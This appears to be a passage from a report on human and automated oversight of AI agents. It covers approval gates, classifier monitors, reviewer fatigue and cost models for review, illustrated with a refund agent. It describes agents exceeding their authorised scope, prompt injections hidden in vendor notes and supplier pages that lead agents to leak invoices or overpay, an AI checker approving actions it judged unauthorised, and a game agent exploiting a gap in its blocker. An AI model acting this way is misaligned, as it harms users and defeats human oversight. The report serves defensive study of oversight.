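A manager who finds this too much can lower the cap or order more frequent reviews.

The assessment should also cover combinations of changes. A shorter delay and fewer photos might each be harmless, but together they could attract people who make false claims and switch between the two excuses. The two numerical settings have only $4 \times 3 = 12$ combinations, so the shop can examine all of them.

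Four proposals show how the plan would work:

| The agent's proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the limit to four days, after passing every test | Takes effect, and the system logs it |
| Lower the limit to four days, tested on star ratings because the courier's records are missing | Goes to the manager, because the test was not the one in the plan |
| Lower the limit to three days, with excellent results | Goes to the manager, because three is outside the range |
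| Stop trusting "delivered" scans from a courier that often gets them wrong | Goes to the manager, because the plan has no change of this kind |

The last proposal may be the most valuable of the four, but customers with lost parcels will have to wait while the manager considers it. If similar proposals keep arriving, the manager can add a new kind of change to the plan, such as a list of couriers whose scans need a second check.

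The approval should lapse when the refund policy changes or the agent gets new weights, because the manager relied on tests of the old policy and model. For a model hosted by another company, Akhtyamov recommends fixing the model version and regularly rerunning the same test prompts. If the answers change noticeably, the shop can suspend the plan and return to approving changes one at a time until it has repeated the tests.

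## How well people review what agents ask them to approve

Even with a good plan, some of the refund agent's proposals will reach the manager, who is supposed to notice the bad ones. The largest measurement of how often reviewers notice bad proposals comes from coding agents, which can ask a programmer for permission dozens of times a day.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier decides whether a command can run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and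 the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
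| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

The testers also got worse over time. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

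Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and a programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The comparison also omits how many safe commands each side refused, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's classifier probably didn't do that, since *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

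The bigger limit for the shop is that the study covered action approval, not change approval. A dangerous command is visible in the prompt, but a bad refund rule can look sensible. A manager who reviews two rules a month does have more time for each, though. The shop therefore can't use the 13.6% to estimate how many bad rules its manager would catch, and none of the studies below measured that either.

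### Flagged sessions and rejection rates

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

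These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much better. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged each kind. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

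Another comparison concerns the size of the decision. Users reject only 3% of requests for a single permission but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they pay closer attention to plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at finding bad ones. If $b$ is the share of requests that are bad, $d$ the share of bad requests that users reject and $f$ the share of good requests that they reject, the overall rejection rate is

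$$r = bd + (1-b)f.$$

A rejection rate of 39% could mean that 39% of plans are bad and users catch them all, or that users reject 39% of good and bad plans alike and aren't telling them apart. Many rejections may also be requests for a different approach. To measure $d$, someone has to know which requests are bad, as the vendor did in the study with testers.

### Limits that nobody has stated

Automated review is much weaker when an action is harmful only because of something the user meant but didn't write. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This was partly because its classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the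 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%, but measured it on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task and don't regard the two results as contradictory. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

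*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three products. The checkers approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained that limit. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the limit that the action broke was missing from both the request and what the agent had read.

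The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again.

| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved, without → with the sentence | Authorised actions blocked, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

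Using a stronger model was not a reliable substitute for that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to one, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence in their instructions, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete, whereas a real shop's rules would have gaps. Still, writing down a rule such as "never offer a refund that the customer hasn't requested" takes almost no effort.

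### The case that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing an agent's work weakens the abilities that good review requires. As the agent takes over more of the work, people practise it less and follow it less closely, so they are least prepared when the agent fails in an unusual way. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, worsens the problem.

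The paper also describes a feedback loop in which a developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, so a tired reviewer rewards the agent for confident summaries that are easy to approve. In the shop, the manager's hasty approvals could mislead the agent just as star ratings do.

The paper has stronger evidence that people miss an agent's errors than that using agents makes them worse reviewers. Several studies show that people miss errors. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent was misleading them. But this doesn't show that using agents had weakened their reviewing skills. For skill loss, the paper relies on research into other kinds of automation, people's own reports and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One of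 its sources on programmers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), had 17 participants, 12 of them from the same company. A better test of skill loss would follow people who review an agent for months and compare them with colleagues who still handle some cases themselves.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. People also adapt in unhelpful ways. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files, 80 of which involved automatically approved actions.

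*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines more than growing trust, so a long run of approvals is a poor reason to relax review.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Reviewing a whole piece of work gives people more context, but it doesn't ensure they check the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers review functions written by a coding agent. Some contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

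In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did at least one check beyond the supplied tests. A check produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and the reviewers misread that evidence in five of them. One function was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's charges but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would never reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately. The shop's gate should therefore show the manager cases likely to expose a fault.

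*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that asking people for approval less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

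- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- A second group answered only ten prompts, because a model allowed the other eight actions. All seven excessive actions were among the ten, but the group blocked 53.9% of them.
- A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 40%.

The third group mostly chose the rule "ask me", and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. It isn't clear why, but writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The session was too short to test whether fewer prompts help over a working day, when fatigue matters more.

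For the shop, moving minor changes off the manager's desk makes sense only if the manager spends the time saved on the remaining ones.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

Approval prompts sometimes leave out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem.

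The researchers gave 80 volunteers a total of 960 such decisions, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, user's original instruction, full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

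In the last format, the reviewer reads in one sentence that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that sentence. Those records come from software that logs the agent's actions and never relies on the agent's description of them.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. Half of the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe. Real reviewers see a far smaller share, so they would probably be less alert.

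A clearer display can also create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate, and were more confident when they missed an error. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In an earlier test, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a pizza order, when the basket contained only two. Reviewers should be able to check the result itself, in this case the basket, as well as the agent's log.

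### Planted test cases and limits on load

A planted test case is a request that the organisation knows is bad and inserts among the real ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends such cases as a direct measure of a reviewer's attention, and suggests that missing one could lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. The study with 1,053 testers used much the same method. As in that study, the system must prevent a planted change from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

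Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is thin. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first solutions had failed. Practice may explain some of the improvement. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from just six people. If alertness fades this quickly, an annual test would do little to maintain it.

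Measuring the manager's catch rate would also take the shop a long time. At one planted rule a month, planting 20 rules would take almost two years, and if the manager caught 12 of them, the 95% interval would still run from about 39% to 78%. Planted cases are much more practical for testing the employees who check individual refunds all day.

Limiting the number of requests per sitting is easy, and the decline from 17% to 5% is a good reason to do it. But even if a limit kept reviewers at their early performance, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands. None of these experiments tested breaks or rotation, although research on fatigue in other kinds of work supports both. The paper also recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying task themselves. The manager could decide ten refund requests a week without the agent's help, which would also provide fresh decisions to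 compare with the agent's.

### AI-assisted review

An AI reviewer can decide by itself, choose what a person sees, or prepare the evidence. Claude Code and Codex both let an AI reviewer decide on many actions by itself. Claude Code's auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent decides in place of the user whether Codex may act outside its restricted environment.

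Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Apollo Research, an outside company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

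The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built can also return "unknown". When they used it to block actions, one agent did something unsafe in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. But when some of the records were missing, blocking every "unknown" reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note on what is missing.

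An AI reviewer can also recognise that an action breaks a limit and still approve it. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with explicit limits, Codex's checker rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, but approved 16 of them. In its explanations, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. An unrequested €20 refund is also small, but an AI reviewer that excuses each one could approve thousands. This is another reason to enforce limits in the payment system.

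For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves. The study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands tested how they respond to prompts in the middle of other work. A planned review of one important change is a different task and should be tested separately.

### An approval request for a revised refund rule

Suppose the agent wants to lower the limit for late-parcel refunds from five days to three. This is outside the pre-approved range, so the manager has to decide. The request could look like this:

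| Part of the request | What the manager sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule | "Refund parcels at least five days late if the customer asks." | The policy file, word for word |
| Exact change | "Five" becomes "three", and nothing else changes | A comparison of the two versions |
| Expected effect | About 100 more refunds a day, costing €3,000 a day or €90,000 a month | Order and payment records |
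| Supporting feedback | 1,200 five-star ratings, 1,150 of them from customers who had just received a refund | Ratings matched to payments |
| Past cases that would change | 20 chosen at random, including six in which the customer only wanted to know where the parcel was | The gate's replay |
| Unknown | How many more people would claim once word spreads | A note from the employee who ran the test |
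| Undoing it | The old rule can return within a minute, but the shop can't count on recovering the money | The version store and payment system |

The manager should be able to open the records behind each figure. The row on undoing the change is there because *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable. The agent's argument for the change should come last, under a separate label.

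Before showing the figures, the form should have the manager enter how much the shop is willing to spend each day on earlier refunds. A manager who has already written "€500" will find it harder to approve €3,000 without scrutiny. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this kind of commitment because people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation once they have seen it. The paper also advises against choosing a reviewer who benefits from approval, so the manager's bonus shouldn't depend on star ratings.

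The manager can approve the rule, refuse it, ask for more evidence, or allow a short trial with a spending cap. If anyone edits the proposal after approval, the system should ask for approval again. If the manager doesn't answer, the five-day rule stays in force.

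## Weighing the cost of oversight against the agent's autonomy

A manager may need half an hour to study the request for a three-day refund rule. That review is worth the time because the rule would cost €3,000 a day, but nobody could spend half an hour on every refund. The shop has to work out which reviews are worth a manager's time and how much it can leave to the agent.

### When a review is worth its cost

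Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $H$ the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, $r$ the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and $c$ the cost of a review. Without a review, the shop expects to lose $pH$. With one, it pays $c$ and still loses $(1-r)pH$ through the errors that the reviewer misses. The review saves money if

$$c + (1-r)pH < pH, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r\,p\,H > c.$$

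Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, each wrong action costs €1,000, and each review costs €2. The reviewer then has to catch at least 20% of the errors for a review to cover its cost. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, people caught 13.6% and the classifier caught 89%. At those rates, a human review would save an average of $0.136 \times 0.01 \times €1{,}000 = €1.36$, less than its cost, and a classifier review would save €8.90.

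Improving reviews may therefore be better than adding more of them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, giving reviewers better evidence raised the share of unsafe requests they stopped from 45% to 76%. With the numbers above, that increase is worth about €3 per review, and the reviewers needed only 17 seconds longer.

For a change that affects $N$ later cases, with harm $h$ in each case if the change is bad, the condition becomes

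$$r\,p\,N\,h > c.$$

Suppose a new rule has a 5% chance of being bad and, if bad, would do €1 of harm in each of 10,000 cases. Even if review catches only 13.6% of bad rules, reviewing this one is worth $0.136 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000 \times €1 = €68$, which pays for more than an hour and a half of an employee's time at €40 an hour. Reviewing a single such case would be worth less than a cent. The catch rate is a placeholder because it comes from commands rather than rules.

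$N$ counts only the cases the rule affects before somebody notices the harm and withdraws the rule. The shop gets 300 complaints a day about late parcels, so 10,000 cases would take about a month. If staff would notice a bad rule within five days, $N$ falls to 1,500 and the review is worth about €10. Approval matters most for changes whose harm would take a long time to notice.

### What the rule leaves out

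Reviewers also stop good actions. If they block a share $f$ of these, and each block costs $B$, the net value of a review is

$$r\,p\,H - f(1-p)B - c.$$

With $f = 10\%$ and $B = €10$, false alarms cost about €1 per review. That hardly matters when a review prevents €8.90 of harm on average. But if only 0.1% of the agent's actions are wrong, a review prevents just €0.89, so the shop would lose money even if the review were free.

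*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a related condition for software that reads financial documents. If the software is right with probability $q$, and a share $e$ of entries is still wrong after review, review is worthwhile only if $q < 1 - e - c/H$. An employee who gets 2% of refund decisions wrong therefore can't improve on an agent that gets 1% wrong, unless the two make errors on different kinds of cases and the shop can tell those kinds apart.

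The catch rate also depends on the reviewer's effort. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer (Claude Sonnet 5.5) checked drafts by another AI and could look up a limited number of facts. There were 25 defective drafts for each limit. The last two columns apply the results to a case with an expected loss of €10.

| Lookups | Defective drafts caught | Net value at €0.60 per lookup | Net value at €1 per lookup |
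|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | €2.60 | €2.20 |
| 3 | 48% | €3.00 | €1.80 |
| 9 | 100% | €4.60 | €1.00 |

A modest change in the price of a lookup moves the best choice from a complete check to a quick one.

A review also delays everything else the reviewer has to do. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this as a cost $\theta$ for each minute of review. If an error escapes a review of $t$ minutes with probability $e^{-\kappa t}$, where $\kappa$ measures how fast the reviewer finds errors, the total cost is $\theta t + pHe^{-\kappa t}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length,

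$$t^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\kappa\,p\,H}{\theta},$$

or no review at all if this is negative. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $pH = €10$, a reviewer whose time costs €1 a minute should spend 3.2 minutes. If a long queue raises the cost to €5 a minute, the best length is zero. This is reasonable for random errors but risky for fraud, because dishonest customers could learn to send their claims in the busiest week of December.

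Reviewers also tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each review beyond a fixed capacity, down to a minimum of 20%. A language model scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, and the riskier ones went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

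Those results follow from a pattern of fatigue that Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The shop can't use them to work out how many reviews are too many, but they do show how an extra review can make the others worse. An attacker can also exploit this. In the simulation, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the policy sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never when it sent 26%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

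The rule's most serious omission is irreversible harm. It treats a 1% chance of losing €1 million like a certain loss of €10,000, although the first could bankrupt the shop. Small chances also add up. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50,000 actions is about 99%. Even if a reviewer catches 89% of the disastrous actions, the chance is still about 42%. For actions that could cause irreversible harm, the shop needs a limit that the agent can't cross, whatever the average cost of reviewing them.

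### Which cases to review first

If employees can't review every case that passes the test, they should start with those where a review saves the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that this order minimises cost for any fixed number of reviews, and that each further review saves no more than the one before.

These aren't necessarily the riskiest cases. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared choosing 20% of a model's answers for review by their risk with choosing them by the value of reviewing them. Both methods found about equally many wrong answers, but a fixed procedure could repair about 102 of those chosen by review value and only 43 of those chosen by risk. Ranking by review value sent nearly all the answers with altered numbers to review, but none of those that distorted the scope of a claim. The shop would still need its random audit to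 find errors that are hard to fix.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, probably because the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out. On 10,000 requests a month, the difference is 960 reviews, or €1,920 at €2 each.

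### How much to leave to the agent

For an adaptive agent, unlike in the cases discussed so far, the harm from one action often depends on how many others go unreviewed, because an unreviewed mistake can enter the agent's memory and lead to more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's offers. By the time of the monthly review, the agent has placed 40 orders at 20% above the market price.

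Their model captures this spread. Let $a$ be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, $c$ the cost of a review, $h$ the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spread, and $\beta$ the strength of the spread. The expected cost per action is

$$T(a) = c(1-a) + h\,a(1+\beta a).$$

The first term is the cost of reviews, which falls as autonomy rises. The second is the harm, which rises faster than autonomy does. The derivative is $-c + h + 2\beta h a$, and setting it to zero gives

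$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}.$$

If $h \ge c$, this is zero or negative, and people should review everything. If $h \le c/(1+2\beta)$, it is at least 1, and they should review nothing. With $\beta = 1.25$, the best share of autonomy is 80% when $h/c = 1/3$ and 10% when $h/c = 0.8$. The table shows the cost per action in both cases if a review costs €3.

| | $h$ = €1 | $h$ = €2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best share of autonomy | 80% | 10% |
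| Cost at that share | €2.20 | €2.97 |
| Cost with everything reviewed | €3.00 | €3.00 |
| Cost with nothing reviewed | €2.25 | €5.40 |

Missing the exact optimum often adds little cost. When harm is low, reviewing no actions costs only five cents more per action than reviewing a fifth of them, and when harm is high, reviewing everything costs only three cents more than the optimum. The expensive mistake is to give a harmful agent full autonomy. A shop that thinks the two values of $h$ are equally likely should use their average, €1.70, which gives 31% autonomy.

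The model assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share $r$, and the errors they miss don't spread, the optimum becomes

$$a^* = \frac{c - r h}{2\beta h}.$$

With $h = €2.40$ and $r = 13.6\%$, the share rises from 10% to 45%. It rises because fewer reviews are worth paying for, even though the agent is no safer, and the cost per action rises from €2.97 to €4.48. If the action earns the shop less than €4.48, the shop should improve its reviews or stop letting the agent take the action.

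Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the parameters of their model, so its percentages are only illustrations. They also recommend setting a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action, within two limits: the law may require a person to decide certain cases whatever the cost, and staff can review only a limited number of cases. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a month and staff can review 1,000, at least 90% will go unreviewed unless the shop hires more staff or slows the agent.

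A rule of thumb from information security is that an organisation should spend at most about 37% of the loss it expects to prevent, but that limit depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. In the lookup example above, the complete check costs €5.40, which is 54% of the expected loss of €10, yet it is still the best of the three choices.

The shop could estimate $h$ by logging a few weeks of refunds and checking which were wrong. Estimating $\beta$ is harder. Mistakes have little chance to spread while employees review nearly everything, so a good record under close review is almost no evidence of what $\beta$ is. If the shop relaxes approval as the agent proves reliable, it should therefore do so in small steps and check at each step whether the harm per unreviewed action has grown. Both values can also change when the agent changes, so *Minimal Oversight* (2026) schedules more frequent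 reviews for the parts of a system that drift fastest.

### The labour of watching an agent learn

The human attention that oversight requires was already a problem with much simpler agents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied agents learning to play three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any move the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A program trained on the person's decisions then took over. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

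The time a person has to watch is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocking program needs, and $\rho$ is the number of frames per catastrophic example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

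The safer an agent is, the longer it takes to collect examples of its mistakes. If the refund agent makes one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions, and an employee needs a minute to review each decision, finding 120 such mistakes takes 2,000 hours. Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out catastrophes deliberately. The shop could do this by testing the agent on claims designed to mislead it.

Their experiments also show why oversight has to continue while an agent learns. Even after mastering Pong, the agent attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both the agent's learning and the randomness in its choices. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the penalty.

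In Road Runner, an early version of the blocking program worked until the agent had played for 16 million frames, when the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where it could die for extra points without being blocked. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's recorded decisions and retrained the program, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Few reviews of single actions could achieve as much, because each corrected record influenced millions of later decisions.

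### Letting the agent decide when to ask

A person who doesn't watch everything needs something else to alert them when their attention is needed. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) give that job to the agent. They add a control layer to a finished agent. At every step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer either carries it out ("play") or refers it to a person ("ask"). The person decides at the same moment whether to "trust" or "oversee", without knowing the layer's choice.

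| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The person has control in only one of the four cases, when the agent asks and the person chooses to oversee. An agent that doesn't ask can't be overridden, even if the person wants to oversee it. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily. The underlying agent stays fixed, and only the choices about asking and overseeing can change.

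Their first theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy can't hurt the person. Write $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ for the strategies of the agent and the person. The theorem assumes that their expected rewards share a common part $\Phi$:

$$V_A = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + U_A(\pi_H), \qquad V_H = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + U_H(\pi_A).$$

It also assumes that being asked less often never lowers $U_H$, the rest of the person's reward. Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing at some point and is no worse off. $U_A$ hasn't changed because the person's strategy hasn't, so $\Phi$ can't have fallen. Since $U_H$ hasn't fallen either, the person is no worse off.

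The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both sides the same reward, which makes the result obvious. The refund agent violates the conditions if it learns from star ratings, because it can gain from a refund that costs the shop money. A weaker version of the theorem allows the two values to differ by up to $\delta$. In that version, if autonomy benefits the agent by more than $2\delta$, it also benefits the person, though this guarantees very little when $\delta$ is large.

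The second theorem concerns a shared reward that deducts points for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If at least one pair of strategies is completely safe, then some pair loses the fewest points for asking and overseeing among all the safe pairs, and neither side can reduce that loss alone without making the pair unsafe. This follows almost directly from the definition of a minimum. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair, so the experiments matter more.

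In the first experiment, an agent had learned to cross a grid of squares by the shortest route. The researchers then placed lava at three points on that route. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way, and could only substitute a random safe move. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2% of steps.

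The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates software tools. In one, a user asks it to let party guests through a smart lock from 8 PM but gives no end time. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to play the agent and the person. On test scenarios, the agent asked at about 99% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. Early in training, it had asked at about 85% of risky steps and 40% to 50% of safe ones, so it mostly learned to stop asking unnecessary questions. Cursor's coding agent had learned to ask unnecessary questions because its reward didn't penalize them.

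No people took part, and the scenarios assumed that oversight always prevents the harm. In the smart-lock case, setting no end time has a 75% chance of losing 40 points, an expected loss of 30. Asking and overseeing together subtract 6 points, so they are worthwhile only if the overseer catches at least 20% of such errors. If the overseer caught 13.6%, it would be better not to ask.

The assumption that the agent stays fixed is a larger obstacle for the shop. A control layer might learn to request approval for refunds above €200 because those were the risky ones during its training. If the refund agent later starts offering €20 refunds unprompted, the layer won't have learned to request approval for them, so nobody can step in. The shop therefore needs to retest the layer after each change to the agent and keep limits in the payment system that apply whether or not approval is requested.

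### Several agents and one person

An agent that asks at the right moments can still take up too much of a person's time if other agents need the same person. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that each lack one piece of information. In every period, an agent can search the records for it, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or send a question to the person they share. That person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

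For one agent with no other work left, the choice is fairly simple. Let $q$ be the chance that the next search succeeds, $s$ its cost, $w$ the cost of each period of delay, $\eta$ the cost of the person's answer and $v$ the chance that the person is available. While its question waits, the agent should keep searching if

$$q\left(\eta + \frac{w}{v}\right) > s.$$

The bracketed term is what a successful search saves, which is the answer and an average wait of $1/v$ periods. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the information, so $q$ falls and the agent eventually stops searching.

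An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking a person earlier, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer. In one example, adding one unit of work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, even though every agent behaved optimally. A company that judges its agents by how few questions they ask could therefore penalise the better ones.

When one person helps several agents, the best order for answering their questions depends on the whole set of tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang show this with three tasks. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer without help. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should help A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for starting with B. Task C is even less urgent but can't be solved without the person. When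 it is added, starting with B becomes better, at 7.36 compared with 7.65, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A score calculated for each task separately therefore can't give the right order in both situations.

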